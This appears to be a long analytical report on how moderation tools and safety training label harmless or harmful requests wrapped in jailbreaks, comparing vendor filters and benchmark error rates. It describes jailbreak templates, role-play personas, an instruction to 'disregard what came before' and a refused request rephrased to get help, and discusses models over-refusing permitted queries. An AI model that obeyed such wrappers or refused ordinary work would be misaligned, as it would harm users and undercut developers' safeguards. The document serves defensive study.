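The interviews by Inie and colleagues give more detail about a smaller and more unusual group. The participants, interviewed in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, included professors, security testers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time. The reasons they gave included curiosity, fun, worry about what the models might do, hopes of a job, and enjoyment of an audience. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite a rap song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and 100,000 people saw the result.

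None of the interviewees admitted to wanting to do harm. The researchers concede that anyone breaking the law was unlikely to tell them, and they had recruited people who shared their work openly. They also define the activity they studied as non-malicious, so the finding that its practitioners are non-malicious follows partly from the definition. The interviews show that harmless motives exist and can keep someone occupied for an evening, but not what proportion of jailbreakers have them.

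Other research describes motives that neither study covered. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) treats jailbreaking as a way to expose suspected bots on social media. Its example is a widely shared but unverified screenshot of an account that spread misinformation about the war in Ukraine until another user's message revealed it as a language model. *F\*ck Around and Find Out* (2025) proposes a workshop in which non-experts jailbreak chatbots to learn how they behave.

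A user who sends fifteen versions of the same prompt may not intend harm, though persistence may be a better sign of intent than a single wrapper. One interviewee described a "trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two, on a question that had only come up by chance. Most of the amateurs spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt. A company can see much the same log from a hobbyist as from someone running a campaign.

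Even a plain rephrasing can look like evasion. In Moussouris's account of the Fable 5 dispute, quoted by Willison, researchers asked the model to review some code for security issues, and it refused. They then asked it to fix the code, and it did. With further manual work, they turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anyone who thinks the refusal was correct will see the second request as a way around it. Moussouris saw the same two requests as ordinary defensive work, which would make the refusal the mistake.

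The user's intent is also separate from the likely effect of an answer. Inie and colleagues sorted the harms participants mentioned by whether the user sought the harmful result and whether it would affect the user or other people. They give the example of someone who spends twenty turns goading a model into saying something vile and is unlikely to be shocked when it does. But if the model reveals somebody's private information, the risk is serious however playful the user was.

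A user who copies a wrapper out of curiosity means no harm, but ends up with a working drug recipe and may well post it to show off. A would-be stalker who gets a refusal has a worse motive but has done less damage. The research on motives is therefore a good reason to be slow to punish people who write wrappers, but not a reason to give them what they ask for.

### Using two labels

If harm and evasion are different, the obvious solution is to record both. Mariaccia and colleagues do this in the first BELLS benchmark, which has separate axes for harm severity and adversariality. They argue that a good moderation tool must tell harmful content from harmless content even when someone uses "a jailbreak technique to ask a harmless question". But they combine the results into a single score, and they don't say what should happen to a user whose prompt is high on one axis and low on the other.

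Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*, describe a filter that makes the two judgements one after the other. A language model first summarises the strategies in a prompt, such as giving the model a personality or telling it to disregard ethics. The filter converts this summary into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with vectors from known jailbreaks. The measure is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

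similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Two vectors that point in the same direction score 1. If any known jailbreak scores above a threshold, the filter retrieves up to five of the closest matches and gives them to a language model, which judges the intent of the new prompt. If none does, the prompt goes straight to classification.

The second judgement is there because a prompt can closely resemble a jailbreak without being harmful, as Xiang and colleagues point out. They tested the filter on harmless queries disguised with jailbreak strategies and on innocent questions that sound alarming, and it wrongly flagged about 2% of the whole harmless set. So a filter can detect a jailbreak wrapper without classifying the prompt as unsafe because of it. Its final output is still a single verdict, safe or unsafe, which doesn't show whether it detected evasion.

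Neither group fully advocates the two-label rule, which requires separate consequences as well as the separate measurements they make. A company might refuse a prompt with a harm label, answer but log a prompt with only an evasion label, and send an account to a human reviewer if both labels kept appearing. This approach is appealing because the person asking about the egg gets an answer, and the company still learns that the sea cook prompt is circulating.

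A sceptic would object that if the company never acts on an evasion label, it is keeping records about harmless people for no purpose. If it does act on the label, the user with the egg will eventually be penalised, as under the evasion rule but later. The labels may also not stay separate in practice, because a reviewer who sees "evasion" on a file is likely to read the request less charitably, and a language model that has just been shown five jailbreaks may do the same.

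A fair reply to the first part of this objection is that a developer can respond to an evasion label by changing its safeguards rather than acting against the user. If a thousand people send the same template in a week, the developer learns that it is circulating and can test the model against it without knowing who any of them were. The worry that each label will influence how the other is applied is harder to dismiss. A company could hide the evasion label from whoever judges harm, but then the judge would lose the help that Xiang and colleagues wanted the matches to provide.

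### Judging the answer

The clearest advocates of the answer rule are Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, they argue that safety training should focus more on what the model says and less on classifying what the user meant. They give two prompts that ask for the same calculation about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, which had been trained to either answer or refuse, answered one in full and refused the other because its wording suggested a worse purpose. A full answer to either prompt would have been equally useful to a bomber.

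Their alternative, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, gives each answer to a safety-related prompt two scores between 0 and 1 during training. One is for safety, *s*, and the other for helpfulness, *h*. The reward is the product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A complete answer that seriously violates the policy scores 0 for safety and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that leaves out the dangerous part but offers something useful might score 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore favors the most helpful answer that is still safe. On the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 withheld the figures, referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

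OpenAI used to judge prompts by whether they asked for instructions for wrongdoing, or too closely resembled such a request. It now considers whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A broad account of how car thieves usually work is now acceptable, but a detailed guide isn't.

Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained on answers was safer on ambiguous requests, and about as safe as the other on plainly benign and plainly malicious ones. One would expect a difference on ambiguous requests, because their intent is the hardest to judge.

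*DoubtProbe* (2026), which presents a defence against jailbreaks, applies a similar standard. Under its grading instructions, a response counts as harmful "only if it materially assists the harmful request". A safe refusal or a general discussion of safety does not count as harmful, even if the prompt was an outright attack.

People who use chatbots also seem to care more about the answer than about the user's intent. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports a user study in which the model's way of responding accounted for about 22% of the variation in participants' ethical judgements, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. This only weakly supports the answer rule. Participants also rated outright refusals far below full compliance, so they may partly have been judging whether the model was pleasant to deal with.

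The answer rule still needs the prompt. The grader in *DoubtProbe* needs the harmful request to assess whether a response assists it. Yuan and colleagues themselves sorted their test prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, and admit that such judgements are "relatively subjective". They also make a sensible exception based on the prompt. If a user states a clear intention to do harm, such as blowing up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else.

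Xiang and colleagues also object that a filter on answers acts only after the model has produced the harmful text, so nothing else stops the text if the filter misses it. A company that looks only at answers may miss a long series of failed jailbreak attempts. Waibl and colleagues think a moderation tool should block anything that could be dangerous and need not work out which jailbreaks would have succeeded.

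The defence of judging answers is that a model can reason about its answer before giving it, as GPT-5 did with the pyrotechnics question, so the rule does not require waiting for a bad one. A company can still check prompts as well, but a harmless answer does not count as a failure, whatever the prompt looked like.

### The six cases compared

| Case | Request rule | Evasion rule | Two-label rule | Answer rule |
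|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ship's cook** | Harmless | Violation | Evasion only | Harmless: a boiling time |
| **Tracking request in a role-play** | Harmful | Violation | Harm and evasion | Harmful only if the answer helps with tracking |
| **Bare template** | Nothing to label; harmless by default | Violation | Evasion only | Harmless unless the reply itself is harmful |
| **Novelist's violent scene** | Harmless, if it contains no usable method | No violation, but easy to mistake for one | Neither, if the judge believes the novelist | Harmless, if it contains no usable method |
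| **Curious copier** | Harmful | Violation | Harm and evasion | Harmful only if the answer gives the recipe |
| **Person in distress** | Harmful | Violation | Harm and evasion | Harmful if it gives the dose; a supportive reply is not |

The rules come closest to agreeing on the tracking request, where they differ only if the attempt fails. The answer rule does not label a failed attempt as harmful, which suits someone assessing how safe a model is but is less useful to someone deciding whether to close an account.

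The rules differ more deeply on the ship's cook and the bare template, because the dispute is over what a label is meant to protect. If it is meant to protect people from dangerous answers, neither prompt needs one, but if it is meant to protect the safeguards, both users may have been tampering with them. Better evidence about motives would not settle this, because a company that reserves all testing for itself would object even if we knew for certain that the person with the egg was only playing.

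The text can't show whether someone who claims to be a novelist, or to have a system owner's consent, is lying. The evasion rule and the evasion half of the two-label rule therefore depend on a guess about honesty. The request rule and the answer rule don't require this guess, because the scene is equally harmless even if the user is lying about being a novelist. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a grading rubric consistent with these two rules. When a request has both an innocent and a harmful reading, a model scores well if it helps with the innocent one or asks what the user means. Refusing outright when there is a clear legitimate use counts as over-refusal.

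If the answer contains the recipe, every rule labels the prompt harmful, even when the user copied it out of curiosity and had the most innocent motive of anyone who asked for something dangerous. This seems right, because the label describes what the prompt asks for or what the answer contains. It would be unfair as a description of the user, and a company that treated "harmful prompt" as meaning "harmful person" would misjudge many people who were only bored.

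The person in distress is the hardest case. The request rule correctly flags the question as dangerous, and the evasion rule correctly flags the story as untrue, but either label may lead only to a block or an account warning, neither of which is what the person needs. OpenAI's exception for stated intent does not help, because the user has hidden the intent. This subject is already in court, where the Raine family is suing OpenAI over their son's suicide.

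The answer rule does better here, provided the people applying it consider who might be reading. Yuan and colleagues judge an answer's helpfulness partly by how well it supports the user's "underlying well-being". A model could decline to give a dose, offer to write about what the character is feeling, and ask whether the user is all right. That response would give a real novelist material for the scene, though not the dose, and would check on a person in danger, so the model would not need to tell the two apart.

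## How do moderation tools label these prompts?

Software companies have built versions of all four rules into moderation tools, though their documentation rarely presents the rule as a choice. Which rule applies depends on the tool, its settings, and where in the system it runs. A message can go through up to four checks: an input filter screens the prompt, the model decides how to respond, an output filter screens the answer, and a person may later review the account.

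### Two prompts, four checks

Suppose two users send role-play prompts to a chatbot with all four checks. One sends the ship's cook prompt, and the other sends the request for help with secretly tracking someone.

The input filter may receive little text. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, Model Armor screens each prompt as a separate request and keeps no conversation history. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails looks for attacks only in text that the developer has tagged as the user's, according to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. If a developer forgets the tags where Amazon requires them, the filter doesn't look for attacks at all. An input filter that looks for harm should allow the ship's cook prompt and block the tracking request, while one that looks for attacks may block both.

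The model has more information because it reads the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation along with the new prompt. It should give the boiling time and decline to help with the tracking.

The output filter then checks the model's answer. Model Armor checks the answer alone, while Llama Guard 4, a moderation model from Meta, also needs the user's message. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* says that this message "provides important context for the evaluation". For example, the reply "Yes, that would work" looks harmless until one knows the question. The boiling time passes with or without that context, as does a refusal of the tracking request, so this filter matters only if the model has agreed to help.

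A reviewer sees what the system recorded, which varies by product. Model Armor stores no content unless the customer turns on logging, and even then the log may hold only snippets. AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns that Amazon's logs, if enabled, show blocked text in full. Microsoft's security product Defender for Cloud sends jailbreak detections to the customer's security team. Microsoft's filter sorts harmful content into violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and secret tracking does not fit neatly into any of these. A reviewer with only the flags might therefore see the same record for both users, showing a jailbreak and no detected harm.

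### Lists of harms

Llama Guard 4 has fourteen categories of unsafe content, from violent crimes to abuse of a model's ability to run code, but none covers evasion. The tool labels content "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the categories that apply to unsafe content. Meta describes each category as something AI models should not create, so the tool has to classify a prompt by the content requested in it. In effect, it applies the request rule to prompts and the answer rule to answers.

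The ship's cook prompt fits none of the fourteen categories. The tracking request probably belongs under non-violent crimes, where Meta's examples include spyware. It fits less well under privacy, which Meta defines as content containing sensitive information about private individuals, because a person can ask how to follow someone without including such information. Developers can rewrite the category descriptions, and could presumably add a category for evasion, but the tool would not have been trained on the new descriptions.

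The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of moderation models from Alibaba's Qwen team. The models use nine categories, including jailbreaking, which applies only to prompts and covers content that "explicitly attempts to override the model's system prompt or model conditioning". Qwen3Guard can therefore flag a prompt either for attempting such an override or for requesting something harmful, while it judges answers by their potential harm. A developer who acts only on the verdict will block harmless jailbreaks along with harmful requests, but one who also reads the category can treat them differently.

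Whether the ship's cook prompt counts depends on the word "explicitly". The user has described a character who follows his own rules, but has not told the model to abandon its own. A careful human reader would probably not flag it.

Qwen3Guard also has three severity levels: safe, controversial and unsafe. "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or might be judged differently across applications. The team had few examples of such content, so they used classifiers to find more. They split the training data in half and trained a strict and a lenient classifier on each half by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. (The report is inconsistent about which mixture makes a classifier stricter, but the method only requires that the two differ.) Each pair then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and examples that received different labels from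 the two classifiers were marked controversial. People may or may not disagree about those same examples.

Developers using Qwen3Guard choose whether to treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The largest model matched the published labels better in strict mode on five of seven English prompt benchmarks and better in loose mode on the other two, so the benchmarks evidently have different thresholds for unsafe content. If Qwen3Guard labeled the ship's cook prompt controversial, a company using strict mode would block it and one using loose mode would answer it.

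### Separate attack detectors

Meta also makes a tool that labels only evasion. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model labels a prompt "malicious" if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, "regardless of whether the prompt is potentially harmful" and whether or not the attempt would succeed. This is the evasion rule, but Meta applies it narrowly. The tool detects explicit, known patterns, and Meta dropped a wider "injection" label from the previous version because it was "too broad to be useful". The bare template would almost certainly trigger the tool, but the ship's cook prompt might not, because it never mentions the model's instructions.

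Prompt Guard processes at most 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, roughly a page, and Meta advises developers to split longer inputs. Splitting may separate a long template from the question, but this makes little difference because Prompt Guard's label doesn't depend on the question.

Meta intends Prompt Guard to complement filters for harmful content. A developer who runs it alongside Llama Guard gets one label for evasion and another for harm, but the two-label rule also requires the developer to respond differently to each. If the developer blocks prompts that get either label, the person asking about the egg is no better off than under the evasion rule.

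Microsoft lets developers choose what happens when its Prompt Shields tool detects an attack. The tool returns a "jailbreak" field with two values, one for whether it detected an attack and one for whether it filtered the prompt. Developers can set it to annotate instead of block, which lets the prompt through with a note attached. Microsoft suggests this setting to developers who get too many false positives.

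Microsoft's description of role-play attacks covers prompts that tell the system to act as a persona without the usual limits, as well as prompts that give the system human qualities such as "emotions, thoughts, and opinions". The ship's cook probably fits this description because he has an opinion about rules. Read literally, the description is broad enough to include a character in almost any novel. Microsoft presumably means only personas that help the user get around the system's rules, since that is how it defines an attack in general.

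Google's Model Armor also separates its jailbreak filter from its filters for harmful content, and each has its own confidence threshold. Google suggests starting the jailbreak filter at medium confidence and the hate speech and harassment filters at high, so the service flags a suspected jailbreak on weaker evidence than suspected hate speech. Google also recommends different settings for prompts, to catch malicious inputs, and for answers, to catch leaks and harmful content. Model Armor therefore applies the evasion rule to prompts and the answer rule to answers. A developer can soften the evasion rule by choosing a mode that logs violations without blocking them, which Google advises as a starting point.

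Google's definition says that jailbreaking lets a model produce responses that it "was originally designed to avoid". The ship's cook prompt is not a jailbreak under this definition, regardless of how the classifier labels it, because models are not designed to avoid giving boiling times.

Amazon lists prompt attacks as one of six categories of harmful content, alongside hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct. This resembles Qwen3Guard's arrangement, but AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that one statement can score in several categories and that developers can set the strength of each filter separately. The tracking request could score for both misconduct and prompt attack, and the ship's cook prompt only for prompt attack. At low strength, a filter blocks only high-confidence matches, and at high strength it also blocks low-confidence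 ones.

Amazon's definition of a jailbreak requires an attempt to get harmful content, but its definition of prompt injection does not. In its example of injection, which resembles the ship's cook example, a customer tells a banking assistant to disregard what came before, become a professional chef, and explain how to bake a pizza. The request is as harmless as the one about eggs, but it tries to override the assistant's purpose, which is to discuss banking. The same message might not override anything if sent to a general chatbot.

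The tags on user text exist for a related reason. A developer's instruction that the assistant is a polite banking adviser has the same form as a user's attempt to give it a different role, so a filter that checked both would sometimes flag the developer's instruction. Whether a sentence is an attack therefore depends partly on who wrote it, which the sentence alone does not show. Harm labels have less of this problem, since a request for help with stalking is harmful whoever writes it.

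### Tools that start from a written policy

OpenAI took another approach with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the models interpret a policy the developer supplies each time they run. They have no built-in position on how to label these prompts. A developer could write that fictional framing never counts against a prompt, or that it always does, and switch between the two without retraining the models.

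A developer writing such a policy has to decide cases that a list of categories leaves open. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy of about 400 to 600 tokens, with short examples of content that violates it and content that doesn't. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and tells developers to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. A developer who wants to be lenient on role-play and strict on evasion would have to specify how to label the ship's cook prompt.

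The guide's sample spam policy has two labels, one for text that contains spam and one for requests for spam. An advertisement gets only the first label, and a request to write a sales blast gets only the second. Applied to adversarial prompts, this distinction would help the teacher who pastes in a manipulative prompt and asks what is wrong with it, because the message contains an attack but the teacher isn't attempting one.

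The models are slower and more expensive to run than ordinary classifiers, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to select relevant content before applying its policy reasoning. The reasoning stage can correct a small classifier's false alarm, but it never receives the prompts that the classifier missed. OpenAI also says that traditional classifiers trained on thousands of examples will probably do better than these models on a given task.

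Anthropic also starts from a written document, but uses it in training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a "constitution" that lists permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for each category. Other software then translates or paraphrases them, or rewrites them in known jailbreak styles. These changes preserve the meaning, so the label stays the same, in line with the request rule.

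The one exception was a rule about form. Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to block prompts meant to set up a code with the model, or to disguise the answer so that nobody could understand it without the prompt. They did this because the output classifier received answers without the prompts that produced them.

That output classifier gives a new score after each word fragment and can stop an answer partway through. In training, every opening stretch of an answer carries the label of the whole answer. If *y* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and *p*ₖ is the predicted probability of harm after *k* fragments, the main part of the training penalty for an answer of *T* fragments is:

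penalty = −Σₖ [*y* log *p*ₖ + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*ₖ)], for *k* = 1 to *T*

When a harmful answer starts with an innocent sentence, training penalizes the classifier for failing to predict harm from that sentence onwards. The classifier therefore learns to predict whether an answer will become harmful, which lets Anthropic apply the answer rule before the answer is complete.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a system that reads each answer together with its prompt. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, an answer in code is easier to recognise when the prompt that set up the code is there too. A cheap probe screens all traffic, and suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger check instead of meeting an immediate refusal. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the model has already computed in producing its answer. *Constitutional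 Classifiers++* (2026) gives the cost for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each, where every number needs one multiplication and one addition:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per word fragment

A small separate classifier uses several orders of magnitude more compute than the probe. A false alarm from the probe does not by itself block anything, so Anthropic can set a low threshold for flagging. Anthropic reports that the new system refuses fewer harmless queries than the old one.

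These classifiers deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The egg and the tracking request are both outside their scope, so Anthropic has to rely on the model's training or other safeguards to stop the tracking request.

| Tool | Where evasion appears | Position built in | Likely label for the ship's cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama Guard 4** | Nowhere | Request rule for prompts, answer rule for answers | Safe |
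| **Qwen3Guard** | One of nine categories, for prompts only | Evasion and request rules for prompts, answer rule for answers | Safe, unless the cook counts as an explicit override |
| **Prompt Guard 2** | The only thing it labels | Evasion rule | Benign, if no known pattern matches |
| **Prompt Shields** | A separate field | Two-label rule if set to annotate, evasion rule if set to block | Detected as role-play |
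| **Model Armor** | A separate filter | Two-label rule if set to log, evasion rule if set to block | Not a jailbreak by Google's definition |
| **Bedrock Guardrails** | One of six categories, with its own setting | Two-label rule if set to detect, evasion rule if set to block | An attack only if it overrides the developer's instructions |
| **gpt-oss-safeguard** | Wherever the developer's policy puts it | Any of the four | Depends on the policy |
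| **Anthropic's 2026 classifiers** | Nowhere, though the prompt helps to interpret the answer | Answer rule | Harmless |

### How training data teaches a rule

A moderation tool's documentation describes what its makers want it to flag, but the classifier can learn a different rule from its training examples. If every role-play prompt in those examples is harmful, the classifier can label them all correctly by flagging role-play.

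Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, designed a dataset that prevents this by making a classifier trained on it rely on the request itself. They generated plain prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and then rewrote prompts of both kinds using tactics collected from real conversations. Of the rewritten prompts that appear in the training data without an answer, 11,289 are harmful and 11,411 are harmless. The plain prompts generated for the same part of the dataset include 10,451 harmful and 3,086 harmless ones. Among these examples, then, a rewritten prompt is less likely to be harmful than a plain one. That isn't true of real traffic, and the researchers didn't mean it to be.

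WildGuard separately labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the model refused. The refusal label is there to detect over-refusal. If someone asks how to "kill" a computer process, a correct explanation and a needless refusal are both harmless answers, so a tool that checked only for harm could not tell them apart. If a model refused the ship's cook prompt, WildGuard would label both the prompt and the answer harmless and mark the answer as a refusal, which identifies the mistake. WildGuard has no label for evasion, so it combines the request rule with the answer rule.

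Even people who have the same instructions disagree about these labels. Rao and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 1,725 prompts and answers, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement between the annotators was 0.72 on whether the model had refused, but only 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether the answer was harmful. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than expected by chance. The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote, so some labels in their test set are two-to-one decisions recorded as fact.

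Labels can also come from other software. For prompts taken from real conversations, Rao and colleagues used labels from OpenAI's moderation tool. The Qwen team had several of its own language models vote, guided by a small set of human-labelled examples. If the older tool tends to flag fiction, the new one can inherit that tendency even if nobody chose the evasion rule.

The Qwen team also wrote matched pairs of prompts to stop the classifier from reacting to irrelevant words. One pair asks how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the classifier learns not to treat "make" as evidence of harm. For wrappers, a matched pair would put the egg question and the tracking question to the same ship's cook.

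Customers influence the labels as well. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a moderation tool that the Chinese security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. The company's own security staff wrote most of the tool's training data, about 200,000 records, to clients' requirements. Between April and June the developers looked for threats that the tool was missing and selected six. Three were unfamiliar ways of asking, including a kind of role-play. The other three were harms that the tool had not been trained to recognise, such as help with gambling. If a tool has no training examples of gambling, a user can get a gambling question past it without a jailbreak, and adding more examples of jailbreaks would not fix that.

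### Templates without a request

Many jailbreaks are reusable. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides such a prompt into an exploit, which is the reusable template, and a payload, which is the harmful instruction or question the user puts into it. These correspond to the wrapper and the underlying request. The paper represents the whole prompt as a concatenation, *x* = *e* | *p*, which fits a template that ends with the payload better than it fits the novelist's prompt.

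In practice, the payload is often missing. Piet and colleagues reviewed 2,674 supposed jailbreaks that an earlier project had collected from online forums and prompt-sharing sites. They confirmed 866 as reusable templates with no payload and only 72 as reusable templates with one. People had shared the templates for others to fill in, so the researchers gave each a different harmful question from existing datasets.

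This made the templates useful for testing jailbreak detectors, but it also decided the labels in advance, because every template in the finished dataset comes with a harmful request. The harmless prompts came from ordinary chatbot conversations. Piet and colleagues discarded the forum collection's own harmless prompts because so many involved role-playing or world-building and didn't represent normal use. That was reasonable, but the discarded prompts were probably the ones most like the ship's cook example. A detector trained on the resulting 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts can rely mostly on the template to tell them apart, whereas one trained on WildGuard's data can't.

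Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that tests the template separately, using only prompts that have already produced a harmful answer. A language model splits each prompt into template and payload. The monitor then puts ten other harmful questions into the template and sends the resulting prompts to a small test model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the template as a jailbreak. If they all repeat the harm in the original answer, the prompt was probably written for a single purpose.

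The ship's cook prompt would never reach this test, because a boiling time isn't a harmful answer. The researchers accept that their monitor will miss jailbreaks that ask for something harmless. They expect that if a template works and becomes popular, somebody will soon use it for something harmful, and the monitor can catch it then. A company that takes this view can still find out about the template without acting against the person who asked about the egg.

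Tools that don't add a payload vary in how they handle an empty template. Prompt Guard can flag it as an attack, while Llama Guard has no category for it. If the user sends the question in the next message, Model Armor checks that question without the template. A plain question is easier to classify than a disguised one, which makes the missing template a less serious problem for a harm filter.

### Restating the request

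Some defences try to recover the plain request before judging it. RePD, which Piet and colleagues describe as similar to their own approach, separates the payload from the template and asks a model whether the payload is harmful. This applies the request rule in two steps, but if the template contains no payload, the second step has nothing to judge. Intention Analysis, which Xiang and colleagues compare with their own filter, has the model identify the user's main intention and then answer with that in mind. In the ship's cook example, either method should identify a question about boiling an egg.

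Xiang and colleagues' filter does nearly the reverse by starting with the tactics. When they build its library of known jailbreaks, they check that each summary describes a general pattern and leaves out the details of the harmful act. Ordinary questions get summaries too. For example, the summary of a question about killing a computer process describes it as straightforward and neutral in tone.

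Any restatement can be wrong, and the judge may then label a request the user never made. The model that Piet and colleagues use to separate templates from payloads is right 95% of the time. Xiang and colleagues report that Intention Analysis has trouble with more elaborate disguises, including some role-plays, and often makes the model less useful.

It is also unclear how much of the framing a restatement should keep. Dropping the story would distort the novelist's request, but it would help the person in distress by removing their false explanation, so that the model could respond to the danger.

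## How often do models and filters misjudge them?

Moderation tools make few mistakes on plainly worded requests and many more on those wrapped in jailbreaks. The fullest evidence comes from BELLS-O, in which Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Some were specialised tools, such as Llama Guard 4 and the commercial filter Lakera Guard. Others were general models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers used as filters by giving them a short instruction to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. They tested 24 systems on plain prompts and 19 on jailbreaks, including ten that they tested on both.

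### Plainly worded requests

For ordinary content moderation, the researchers used 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones, keeping only clear cases. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model, in strict mode, caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Two general models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Mistral's small Ministral 3B, caught 93.5% and 92.9% of the harmful prompts, and neither rate differed significantly from Qwen3Guard's. They wrongly flagged 0.3% and 1.7% of the harmless prompts, respectively.

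A false-positive rate of zero doesn't mean that a tool never errs. If it flags none of *n* harmless prompts, the upper end of the 95% interval that the researchers used is:

highest plausible rate = *z*² ÷ (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96

For 300 prompts this comes to about 1.3%, or one harmless request in 80.

Several well-known tools did much worse. Llama Guard 4 caught 70.4% of the harmful prompts, and Google's ShieldGemma-2B caught 18.3%. Lakera Guard caught 89.6% but also flagged a fifth of the harmless prompts. The request for help with secretly tracking someone belongs in BELLS-O's privacy category, where the average system caught 76% of prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught fewer than half. The short instruction partly explains Sonnet's low score, because a longer one raised its accuracy on the whole test from 74.5% to 84.5% in a separate trial. The longer instruction lowered GPT-5.2's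 accuracy from 93.9% to 86.1%.

The source of the test prompts can also affect the scores. An uncensored Mistral model had written some of the harmful prompts, and in the first run Ministral 3B had by far the highest score, about 97%. After the researchers had a different model reword those prompts, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores changed little. They think Ministral had been picking up traces of a related model's style.

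### Harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers

Waibl and colleagues tested how filters treat wrapped harmless requests, using 1,945 prompts from three datasets. For the first, they disguised 100 everyday requests in nine ways, such as changing how the text looked, building a scenario around the request or placing it among other questions. This produced 899 usable prompts. The second, BET, contains 836 versions of one harmless sentence, each with a different framing or combination of framings. The other 210 prompts came from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. Each system's false-positive rate is the average of its rates on the three datasets, so BET's variations on one sentence get a third of the weight.

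The median false-positive rate was 50.4% for the five specialised detectors and 14.2% for the fourteen general models. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. GPT-5.4 had a detection rate of 86.4% and flagged 12.5% of the harmless prompts. The table compares some of the systems, including PIGuard, a detector built for prompt injection.

| System | Plain harmful, flagged | Plain harmless, flagged | Wrapped harmful, flagged | Wrapped harmless, flagged |
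|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lakera Guard** | 89.6% | 20.3% | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| **PIGuard** | Not tested | Not tested | 72.7% | 58.5% |
| **GPT-5.4** | Not tested | Not tested | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 89.5% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| **gpt-oss-120b** | 93.5% | 0.3% | 88.2% | 14.7% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 74.0% | 0.0% | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| **Ministral 3B** | 92.9% | 1.7% | 74.4% | 29.3% |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 90.4% | 0.1% | 68.2% | 6.1% |

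GPT-5.2 caught about the same share of harmful prompts with or without a wrapper, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.3% without one to 15.9% with one. A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate, because a filter that flagged prompts at random would flag harmful and harmless ones equally often. Lakera Guard flagged wrapped harmful prompts only 13 percentage points more often than wrapped harmless ones, compared with 74 points for GPT-5.4.

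Some of the disguises in BELLS-O, such as codes and altered spellings, aren't ordinary language, so the most relevant results for the ship's cook are those for prompts that use a role, an authority or a story. On these, the median general model flagged 85.9% of the harmful prompts and 16.8% of the harmless ones. The median specialised detector flagged 70.5% and 70.0%, so its flags did almost nothing to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. PIGuard and another detector, LLM Guard, flagged the harmless prompts slightly more often than the harmful ones. Each system was tested on only 100 harmless prompts of this kind, which gives a margin of error of up to ten points either way, but the gap between general models and specialised detectors on these prompts is far larger.

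Waibl and colleagues suggest that general models do better because they draw on a broad understanding of text. Speed is one reason to use specialised detectors anyway. In the jailbreak tests, the median general model took 37 times as long to return a result as the median specialised detector.

### How far the BELLS-O figures generalise

The repeated BET sentence affects the results for individual tools more than the comparison between the groups. Without that dataset, the median false-positive rates in the researchers' figures are about 44% for the specialised detectors and 14% for the general models, so the gap remains. Excluding BET lowers the rate for the smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 from 26% to 14%, which is no worse than the typical general model.

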